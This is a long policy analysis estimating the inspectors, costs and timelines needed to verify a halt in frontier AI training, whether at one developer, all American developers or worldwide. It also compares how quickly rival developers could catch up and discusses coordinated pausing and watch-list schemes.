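| Time to first reliable assurance | Days to weeks, if auditors get access (estimated) | About a month if chips are off (estimated); 6 to 18 months for monitored data centres (sourced) |
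| Intrusiveness | High for one company, low for its providers' other customers (estimated) | Foreign inspectors at every large site; checks on researchers if the halt lasts (estimated) |
| Largest tolerable error | 80,000 chips, or 3% (estimated) | 80,000 chips, or 0.16% (estimated) |

Verifiers can miss the same number of chips in either halt, because about 80,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year wherever they are. The worldwide inventory therefore has to be 20 times as accurate, measured by the share of chips it misses.

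An inventory alone probably can't be that accurate. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret Chinese project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of discovery. That is about 0.75% of the chip stock in the scenario. The same share of 50 million would be 375,000 chips, nearly five times the limit. The post itself says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

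### How many inspectors?

Nobody publishes a full count of AI data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, but that isn't a count of the sites running now. The distribution below is a guess that adds up to roughly the right number of chips.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Sites | Total chips | Inspection | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
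| Over 100,000 | 150 | 34.5 million | Four people every day | 219,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 400 | 12 million | Two people for two days, twice a month | 38,400 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,200 | 3 million | Two people for two days, four times a year | 19,200 |

The other 500,000 chips, or 1%, are in smaller places. This fits a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

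The largest sites need inspectors every day because technicians keep opening the racks to replace failed chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

If resident inspectors work 200 days a year and travelling ones spend 100 days at sites, the scheme needs

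219,000 ÷ 200 + 57,600 ÷ 100 ≈ 1,670 inspectors

Two support staff for each inspector bring the staff to about 5,000 people. At $250,000 each, including travel and offices, they cost $1.25 billion a year. The search for undeclared sites might take another 500 analysts and investigators, plus $200 million for satellite images, rewards and short-notice visits. The total is about $1.6 billion a year, not counting the intelligence agencies' spending.

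Suppose the single developer has 10 sites with 200,000 chips each and 20 with 25,000 each. Inspecting them just as intensively would take 92 inspectors. A worldwide halt would therefore cover 58 times as many sites but need only 18 times as many inspectors, because most of the extra sites are small.

A domestic regulator with legal powers over the company could do less at each site. It would need 27 inspectors to keep two at each large site on working days and visit the others monthly. Another 30 people could audit the developer's logs and the providers' accounts. With ten investigators and one support worker for each inspector or auditor, the regulator would need about 125 people and $31 million a year. Much of the difference in work between verifying the two halts therefore comes from guarding against cheating by states.

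### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

These numbers can be compared with the IAEA's. Its inspectors measure the nuclear material that countries declare, check the layout of facilities and keep some areas under surveillance, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. In recent years they have done this at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations. The IAEA has a little under 300 inspectors, who spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, and its regular safeguards budget is around €155 million ($180 million).

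The hypothetical AI inspectorate would cover about a third more sites than the IAEA, with six times as many inspectors, 20 times as many days in the field and nine times the budget. Uranium in a sealed container stays where it is between visits, but a cluster can switch from serving customers to training within minutes, so inspectors would have to be on site more often until equipment can monitor the chips reliably.

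The cost per inspector looks reasonable. The IAEA spends around $640,000 per inspector, including laboratories and support, and at that rate 1,670 inspectors would cost $1.1 billion, close to the $1.25 billion above. The number of inspectors needed at each large site is much less certain. With two a day at each site instead of four, the total falls to about 1,120 inspectors. With 30 at each, the maximum the INF treaty allowed at a missile factory's gate, the large sites alone would need 4,500.

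The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, is a closer match for a narrow halt. It has a budget of roughly €80 million a year and about 500 staff, and it makes around 240 industrial inspections in a normal year. Checking one AI developer would cost perhaps a third as much.

### The figures for Plan A

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said his team estimated that developing and manufacturing the initial hardware, such as kits that restrict existing data centres to inference, would cost "single-digit billions" of dollars. Each new data centre would cost something like 0.1% or 1% more. He gave no breakdown and stressed that the team was uncertain.

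The first figure is low but possible. Even $10 billion comes to only $50 for each of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, or $5,000 for a rack of 100. That might buy a power meter, taps on the cables and a device that limits the data rate, but it leaves little for re-running outputs. A verifier who re-ran 1% of them would need about 2 million extra chips, costing roughly $60 billion at 2025 prices. Re-running 0.01% would take 20,000 chips and around $600 million, so the estimate is realistic only if small samples are enough.

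The surcharge on new buildings may matter more in the long run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if present trends continue, the hardware in the leading system of 2030 will cost $200 billion. A surcharge of 0.1 to 1% on that hardware would be $200 million to $2 billion for one system, and the upper figure exceeds the yearly cost of the whole inspectorate. Owners would pay the surcharge, though, and could probably afford it.

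### What the extra sites add

Some costs are the same for one site as for a thousand. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway that would copy a cluster's traffic with passive optical splitters and block hidden signals in the timing or addressing of messages. It is meant to work without a processor that both sides must trust. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Showing that it could withstand a state's attacks would cost far more, but engineers would have to do most of that work only once.

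A domestic regulator could check one company without such a device. If the Chinese government also wanted proof, the regulator and its foreign counterparts would need nearly all the same engineering for one-twentieth of the chips, so verifying a halt at one company to a foreign government takes the most engineering per chip.

A few owners hold most of the computing hardware, which reduces the work of verifying a worldwide halt. Inspectors could agree access rules with five companies, learn how their data centres work and then apply the same procedure at dozens of similar sites.

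The last 1% takes much more work per chip. Suppose those 500,000 chips are in 10,000 places with 50 chips each, and two inspectors spend one day a year at each place. That would take 20,000 person-days a year, about six times as many per chip as at the largest sites, but would add only 200 inspectors. Most of the work would be finding the 10,000 places, which aren't on any list. Inspectors couldn't safely ignore these chips, since a violator who gathered a sixth of them would have enough for a forbidden run.

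### How soon could checking begin?

The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation", though it accepts that some measures may need Congress. No American law yet lets officials enter a data centre and read its job logs for this purpose, so auditors would at first depend on the company's consent. If the company agreed, they could watch the largest clusters stop on the first day and check the list of jobs against the chips within a week or two. The providers' first monthly records would arrive after that.

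The group expects a halt between rival countries to start more slowly, because governments have to agree on auditors and the checks have to withstand a state's attempts to evade them. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Friedman objects that Plan A would have to cover about 99% of the world's computing power, though by the plan's own assessment many essential systems don't exist. Kokotajlo, replying to a similar challenge, says the technology only makes the plan cheaper, since inspectors could go to the data centres today and confirm by touch that the chips are cold.

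The visits might not take long. Suppose 300 inspectors, about as many as the IAEA has, work in 75 teams of four. If a large site takes a week including travel, and any other site takes two days, then:

- 150 large sites take 14 days
- 400 medium sites take another 11 days
- 1,200 small sites take another 32 days

After 25 days the teams would have seen 93% of the chips switched off. They would then need seals, cameras and power meters to check that the chips stayed off. The 25 days would start only after governments had exchanged lists of sites and issued visas, which could easily take longer than the visits.

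The chips' owners would lose far more than the inspections would cost. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime, or over 5% of its value. That is only a rough guide to the cost of switching off a centre that is already open, but it implies a loss of about $5 billion for each million H100-equivalents left idle for a year. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would need 6 to 18 months to build monitored data centres. At that rate, idling 40 million H100-equivalents for that long would cost $100 billion to $300 billion.

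Six months looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation would be verifiable after five years of serious work, but they deliberately assume the worst. In their analysis, developers can split training across small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and the agreement has to cover secret military uses of AI. Verification is easier under Plan A because nearly all AI research is published. Two governments that insisted on keeping their research secret would probably need longer than 18 months.

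### Research that makes training cheaper

A worldwide halt that lasts for years also has to slow research on better algorithms and training data, because counting and watching chips won't be enough. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, 20,000 hidden chips could do three years from now what takes 540,000 today.

Restricting work on algorithms makes much less sense in a halt at one developer than in a worldwide halt. Auditors could stop the developer's staff from doing this work, but every other company could legally continue it, and the staff could leave to join them.

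Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, without deciding which research to ban. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Mechanisms | Easier to start | Needs more development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work | Reliable lie detection |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Signed statements from several employees, records that inspectors can request | AI review of all code, with proof that it ran every time |
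| Declared chips | 5 | Filters like those companies already use to spot banned requests | Proof that the filters cover everything; checks on training data; chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Company rules against releasing them | Security against states; a reliable upper limit on what a model can do |

Signed statements are one of the easier methods, but Scher doubts they would work against a highly competent adversary. Another, whistleblowing, seems more promising. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

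Small experiments are the hardest to catch. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the advances with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that many unmonitored. Such work typically took 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can perform in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

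Two things make this less hopeless. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a cluster large enough that inspectors might notice it. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, too. Scher's preferred estimate is tens of thousands, though his range is thousands to tens of millions, depending on whom one counts. He also guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative.

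Checking people would not need many more inspectors. If two inspectors spent half a day a year interviewing each of 30,000 researchers, the interviews would take 30,000 person-days, the work of 150 inspectors. Ten resident auditors at each of 20 leading organisations would bring the total to 350, about a fifth more than the worldwide inspectorate already has. The loss of freedom for researchers is a bigger problem, because some of the mechanisms involve monitoring software on their computers, advance review of their plans and international search warrants. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression.

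The small number of researchers would also no longer make verification easier once AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Limits on research would be much harder to verify, which is a reason to start a halt before models reach that level.

### What governments could prepare now

Kokotajlo suggests requiring the monitoring equipment in new data centres before there is any agreement. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year and owners retire few of them, half will be in compliant data centres one year after the rule takes effect, and three-quarters after two years. Governments that later agreed to a halt could leave most chips serving customers instead of switching them off.

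The verification equipment has to exist first. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps and the re-running of computations, which owners could quickly add to existing data centres. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes two trials from summer 2026. In one, Amodo is building a pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. In the other, the start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures.

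Progress seems slow. According to *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, Amodo Design graded the 17 engineering tasks that its approach needs and found four active, six not started and seven not on track. This is a second-hand account of one firm's judgement, but such slow progress would be a problem for a programme that might have to finish in six months.

Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harms, but their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes verification technology among seven areas for action now. They look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing and vetting auditors in advance and settling what they may see. That would help most with verifying a halt at one developer, so it wouldn't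 much narrow the gap in work between verifying that halt and verifying a worldwide one.

Better chip records would narrow it more. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could ruin a deal both sides wanted, because even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are, so it couldn't prove that it wasn't hiding any. He wants the United States either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them. Each government could also start registering the chips on its territory now, before owners resell them, and keep the register secret.

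## How soon would others catch up if only one developer stopped?

A worldwide halt might take 40 to 50 times as much work to verify as a halt at one developer, but it should also protect for longer. How much longer depends on how far behind the rivals are when the leader stops and how fast they progress afterwards.

### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. In May 2026, OpenAI's best public model had 159.4 points, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google was behind OpenAI by

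2.7 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 2.3 months

and Meta by between three and four. The margins of error overlap so much that Google may not have been behind at all.

Epoch AI has also counted 17 changes of lead among developers, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures depend on when companies choose to launch, so they don't measure lag. If two equally good developers took turns releasing a slightly better model every seven weeks, each would keep losing the lead without ever being meaningfully behind. Still, the figures suggest that a developer that halted while in the lead probably wouldn't stay ahead for long.

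A rival may even be ahead in the ability that triggers the halt. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes two hacking tests of American models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% at writing attacks on a web browser's code, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking puzzles, against 66% for Mythos Preview. If a score on one of these tests triggered the halt, the choice of test could determine which company had to stop.

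American developers have a longer lead over Chinese ones. For each day from 2023 to late 2025, Epoch AI calculated how long ago an American model had first exceeded the capability of that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Tests from 2026 mostly give similar numbers, although a developer's choice of tests can make the gap look smaller. On the tests that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private, and found the model about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of science questions, but 44% against 78% on a private programming test. DeepSeek was more modest in its technical paper, which puts the lag at three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations'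 *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

Newer Chinese models haven't changed the gap much. In June, by CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was about six months behind American models overall and four months behind in hacking. Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, followed in July. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware expected the gap to grow to as much as nine months.

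Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This gap also matters because once an open-weight model reaches the trigger, every user has the dangerous capability, and users who run the model themselves can remove its safeguards.

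### What the gaps leave out

The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model isn't significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is a lag of about seven months at a rate of 14 points a year.

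Developers also release models in steps, so two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, from the newsletter scaling01, points out that comparing the follower with the next leading model above or below it will over- or underestimate the gap. It favors fitting a smooth line through each side's models and comparing the lines.

A gap in test scores can be more misleading than a gap measured in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trail by only 3%. The estimate compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on a single test, LiveBench, and those two scores don't show how many months of work separate the companies.

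An average can also hide a complete failure at the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American government institutes. Kimi K3 scored 32% at developing attacks on browser code, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But in 41 attempts it never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes don't convert these results into a gap in months. If the trigger were running code on a well-protected target, the relevant gap could be longer than the overall one.

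All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. A developer would probably cross the trigger with an unreleased model, as OpenAI did with Astra, and its rivals have unreleased models too. To measure the real gap on the day of a halt, a regulator would have to test those models as well.

### From a gap to a catch-up time

A simple formula turns a gap into a catch-up time:

T = g / s

Here g is the gap in months when the leader stops, and s is the follower's speed relative to its speed before the halt. If the follower carries on as before, s is 1 and it closes a six-month gap in six months. If it slows to half speed, closing the gap takes a year.

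The follower may slow down because it has less to copy. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Followers also learn from the leader's published research and from seeing which products work. Once the leader stops improving, it gives followers no new models or methods to learn from. The slowdown would be gradual, since existing models stay on sale during a training halt and followers can keep distilling them. If the leader never sells the model that crossed the trigger, followers can distil only its weaker predecessors.

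Other effects would speed the follower up:

- Researchers at the halted company may leave for a rival where they can still train models, and take their knowledge of its methods with them.
- The halted company may give up rented chips, which rivals can take over.
- Customers who want better models will eventually switch, and their payments will fund the rivals' training.
- Rivals can use the halted company's existing models to write code and run experiments.

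More chips don't speed up research in proportion. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI, assumes that a developer needs four times the research computing power to work twice as fast. On that assumption, a rival that gained 25% more chips would speed up by only about 12%. The assumption is part of a scenario and wasn't measured, but it suggests that hired staff could matter as much as freed chips.

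The formula doesn't cover theft, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are still far from secure enough to keep out a hostile state. If the chance of a successful theft were 3% a month, it would be about 9% over a three-month halt and 31% over a year. ChinaTalk points out that a thief would still need a lot of chips to run a stolen model for many users.

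A halt could also reduce the damage from theft, because a company that races ahead with weak security may be building better models for someone else to steal. The AI Futures Project suggests that a developer that slowed down and worked hard on security might end up with a longer lead over China at the most dangerous capability levels. That seems plausible, provided the company uses the time to improve its security.

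### Three halts compared

The table applies the formula to the three possible scopes.

| Who stops | Gap to the nearest follower | Follower's relative speed | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American developer | 2 to 3 months | 0.8 to 1.2 | About 2 to 4 months |
| All American developers | 4 to 8 months | One-third to two-thirds | About a year |
| Everyone, with one hidden project | 6 months | About 0.16 | About 3 years |

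If one American company halted, the others would still have their own chips, staff and research, so they would depend much less on copying it than trailing developers do. Their relative speed therefore seems close to 1. The protection could last less than two months if a rival had an equally good model that it hadn't yet released, or longer if the halted company was unusually strong in the ability that triggered the halt.

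**All American developers.** In August, the AI Futures Project put the raw American lead at about four to eight months. It also estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese progress relies heavily on distilling American models and using algorithms discovered by American companies. Rearranging the formula gives the speed this implies:

s = 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.33 to s = 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67

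The group therefore expects Chinese developers to move at between a third and two-thirds of their earlier speed. It doesn't explain its one-year figure, which is sensitive to small differences in speed. To close a six-month gap, Chinese developers would need 18 months at one-third of their earlier speed, nine months at two-thirds, and six months if they didn't slow down.

Chinese developers' position has worsened since August. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, as saying that the American chip rules and the measures against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Chinese companies are moving to domestic chips in response, and Alibaba says it is training its next models on its own chips.

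Combining the longer gap of nine months with a speed of one-half would partly count the same effect twice, giving an estimate of 18 months for Chinese developers to catch up after an American halt. The formula compares the follower's speed after the halt with its speed just before. If American companies have already made distillation much harder, Chinese developers have less to lose when American training stops, so their relative speed should be closer to 1. At three-quarters speed, they would close a nine-month gap in a year. The best estimate is still about a year, with a range of perhaps six to 18 months.

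If every developer stops, nobody catches up, so the formula applies only to a project that breaks the halt in secret. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese companies have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents suitable for frontier training. Suppose a hidden project had about a tenth as many, 375,000, which matches the AI Futures Project's median estimate scaled to today's stock. Under Gan's assumption, research would run at about 32% of its former speed. If having nothing new to copy halved that to 16%, closing a six-month gap would take a little over three years.

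This figure is very rough. A hidden project could use all its chips for research, while a company needs many of its chips to serve customers. But the project's chips might be scattered across small sites, and it would have fewer researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, which is possible if inspectors keep hidden clusters small. A breakout time of three years matches only the lower end of that range.

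In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research during a halt would halve the danger from its later models every 2.9 months. Three months would roughly halve the danger, and a year would reduce it to about one-eighteenth. Gan fitted these values to the AI Futures Project's judgements and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If only one developer halted, its rivals also might not use what it had learned.

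### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Each year, better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Published estimates of the yearly reduction include a factor of about 3, which MIRI uses, a factor of about 6, and a factor of between 16 and 60. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today, if the training time stays the same.

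| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 | 24 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Less than 1 |

The last row is surely wrong by the third year, since no such trend can continue indefinitely.

The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Some analysts measure how well a model predicts text, which leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Others use scores on tests of reasoning and programming, which reflect those improvements. The highest estimates measure catching up by comparing a leading model with the later model that matched it using the least computation. The later model's developer may have distilled the leading model or trained specifically for the tests, and its computation total doesn't include the work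 that went into any model it copied.

Epoch AI's data on three models show that estimates of how quickly training efficiency improves depend heavily on which models are compared. Google trained Gemma 3 27B, a small model released in March 2025, with about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier and scores slightly lower. This implies that efficiency improved 3 times a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nine months before Gemma with almost the same score, took perhaps 12 times as much compute as Gemma. That implies an improvement of about 30 times a year, although the training figure for Claude is speculative.

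Comparisons over short periods can also make one company's inefficiency look like progress. In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 came out a month after DeepSeek's R1 and had nearly the same score, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power.

The higher estimates are more relevant to a single-developer halt, because followers can still copy the remaining leaders. Small developers could reach the halted model's level soon after the large ones do. Progress should be slower under a worldwide halt, since researchers would have no new frontier models to distil and far fewer chips for experiments. If a ban on research cut the pace of progress to a tenth, the computing power needed would fall by 10% a year on the lowest estimate and by 34% on the highest. After five years, the number of chips needed would have fallen from 100,000 to 58,000 or 13,000, respectively.

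### The halted developer's own rebound

If the developer keeps buying chips during the halt, it resumes with far more computing power than it had on the first day. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months and that it normally uses half of that power to make models more capable. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Getting from one point to the other takes 18 months at full speed.

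Let τ be the length of a halt at the start of this period, and T the time until the developer reaches the end, both in years. Gan's equations then give

2^T = 2^1.5 + 2^τ − 1

| Length of halt | Time from restart to the end | Delay compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 3 months | 16 months | 1 month |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

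A one-year halt would therefore delay the final stage by only five months if the developer went straight back to using half its computing power for capability research. Researchers could still use the year to work on safety without a stronger model arriving. But the dangerous period afterwards would shrink from 18 months to 11, leaving less time to notice a problem and respond.

The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and considers it a bigger problem for international agreements than for a domestic halt, because international agreements last longer and more of it could build up. If an agreement collapsed after several years, very fast progress might follow. This worry led the group to propose "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2040*. It thinks such a drastic measure is less important for a domestic halt, which can't last long.

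A regulator could limit the rebound by controlling how much computing power returns to training. In Gan's scenario, a developer that restarts a year late can follow its original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. If the regulator initially capped capability research at one-eighth, the developer would take the full 18 months and could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or do safety research. Auditors would have to keep checking how the developer used its chips after the halt ended, and a company whose rivals had just overtaken it would have strong reasons to object.

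## Could the halted developer be checked fully and its closest rivals more lightly?

A halt at one American developer might protect for only two to four months, because its rivals keep training. A regulator could make the protection last longer by watching those rivals and halting each one when it reaches the trigger. The scheme would have three tiers:

| Tier | May it train frontier models? | What it has to accept |
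|---|---|---|
| Halted developer | No | Full checks of its sites, leases, payments and job logs |
| Near-frontier watch list | Yes, up to the trigger | Reports on large runs, evaluators on site, spot checks of clusters |
| Everyone else | Yes | Nothing directly, but chip sellers and cloud providers report its large purchases and rentals |

The protection would then last until a developer outside the scheme reached the trigger. If the scheme included all the leading American developers, that developer would probably be Chinese. Chinese developers might need about a year to catch up if all American training stopped at once. They would probably need somewhat less time under this scheme, because they could keep copying new American models until each American developer reached the trigger.

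### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed an early version of this idea, which works in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have one, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers receive a warning and also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer and outside experts study the capability and add safeguards.
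5. Work resumes once the model passes a further set of tests, perhaps stricter than those it failed.

Under their pause, developers would halt training and also stop releasing such models, restrict access to similar ones already on sale, and publish no related research.

Alaga and Schuett compare four ways of organising this: public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They find the shared auditor particularly promising because it would be effective and companies might accept it. The auditor would test every participant's models and tell the other participants when one failed.

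They leave open how similar a rival's model has to be before the rival must stop. Under the tiered scheme, a rival stops only when its own model reaches the trigger. Companies would find that easier to accept, but it lets them train up to a level the regulator already considers dangerous.

Parts of the 2023 design now exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies for dangerous capabilities, though each policy binds only the company that wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold that developers broadly share, which a model crosses if it significantly helps non-experts create biological threats. Each developer still has to judge what counts as significant help.

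METR comes closest to being the shared auditor. Then called ARC Evals, it was the only organisation that Alaga and Schuett thought could do the job, and it has since worked with four of the largest developers. But it can't order a pause, and no company has announced that METR is allowed to warn that company's competitors.

The rest is still only proposed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body that would test models across the industry.

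On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*. A company could pass a threshold only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants an agency to set capability thresholds and block training beyond them unless safety has kept up, but he suggests no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An Axios article republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that the companies' appeals since September had produced no new laws.

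### Getting on and off the list

A regulator could use computing power and the size of training runs to decide whom to test, and use the test results to decide who goes on the list. The following limits are illustrative:

- **Computing power:** the developer owns or rents at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Fithian thinks Astra required.
- **Largest run:** it has completed or is planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. By Fithian's estimate, training Astra took about five times as much.
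- **Capability:** its best model, released or not, is within six months of the trigger.

A developer that meets either of the first two conditions has to be tested, and one that meets the third goes on the list. A cloud company that trains no models of its own doesn't need to be tested, however many chips it has.

The limits on computing power would have to fall over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after about 18 months a developer could match Astra with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, for the same reason, proposes reviewing the thresholds in its suggested rules at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability instead of computing power.

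Revenue would be a worse criterion because a well-funded laboratory could reach the frontier before it had sold anything. Lawfare notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply some of their duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

The six-month margin allows time to get evaluators into a company. In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators access to OpenAI, but Transluce's assessment was not due to start until early December, about 12 weeks later. A rival three months behind could have reached the trigger in that time. A shorter margin would work only if companies signed the access agreements in advance.

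Few developers would leave the list by falling behind, because the trigger stays fixed while they improve. A developer could leave if it stopped frontier training and gave up enough chips to fall below 100,000. It could also leave if two tests, three months apart, put it more than nine months from the trigger, which would mean the earlier result had been wrong. The gap between six months and nine keeps a company near the line from moving on and off the list with every test.

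### Who would be on it today?

If OpenAI's best public model of May 2026 had crossed the trigger, Google and Anthropic would have been between two and three months behind on Epoch AI's index, and Meta between three and four. The gaps for Chinese developers come from tests of other models on other dates, so the table is only a rough guide.

Fully checking one company would take about 125 people. The last column assumes that watching a company takes a fifth as many.

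| Margin | Developers on the watch list | Staff, including those at the halted company |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Google, Anthropic | 175 |
| 4 months | The same, plus Meta | 200 |
| 6 months | The same, plus Moonshot | 225 |
| 9 months | The same, plus Z.ai and DeepSeek | 275 |

Checking even the longest list takes only about a twentieth of the 5,500 people that a worldwide halt might take. The list would grow if the margin stayed at six months, because each developer gets a month closer to the trigger every month if its speed doesn't change. Z.ai, six to seven months away, would join within a month, and DeepSeek, eight months away, would join after two.

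xAI is missing from the table because the comparisons used here don't include it, but its 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would require a test. The twelve companies with published safety policies would make a poor substitute for the list. They include Naver and Cohere, which may be far from the frontier, but none of the three Chinese developers in the table.

The order may have changed since May. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Unreleased models could also change the order. The Axios article says many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

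### How often should evaluators check?

Checks should become more frequent as a rival approaches the trigger. A simple rule is to check again after half the shortest plausible catch-up time:

I = g ÷ (2 × s)

Here, I is the interval until the next check, g is the rival's remaining gap, and s is the highest speed the rival could plausibly reach, relative to its speed before the halt. The regulator should assume a high speed because a late check does more harm than an early one.

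If a rival is three months (13 weeks) behind, continues at its old speed and is checked every six weeks, it will be one week short of the trigger at the week 12 check. If the evaluators report within 72 hours and the regulator stops the run a day later, training will end at least three days before the rival would have reached the trigger. If the evaluators take 15 days, the rival will have crossed the trigger eight days before they report.

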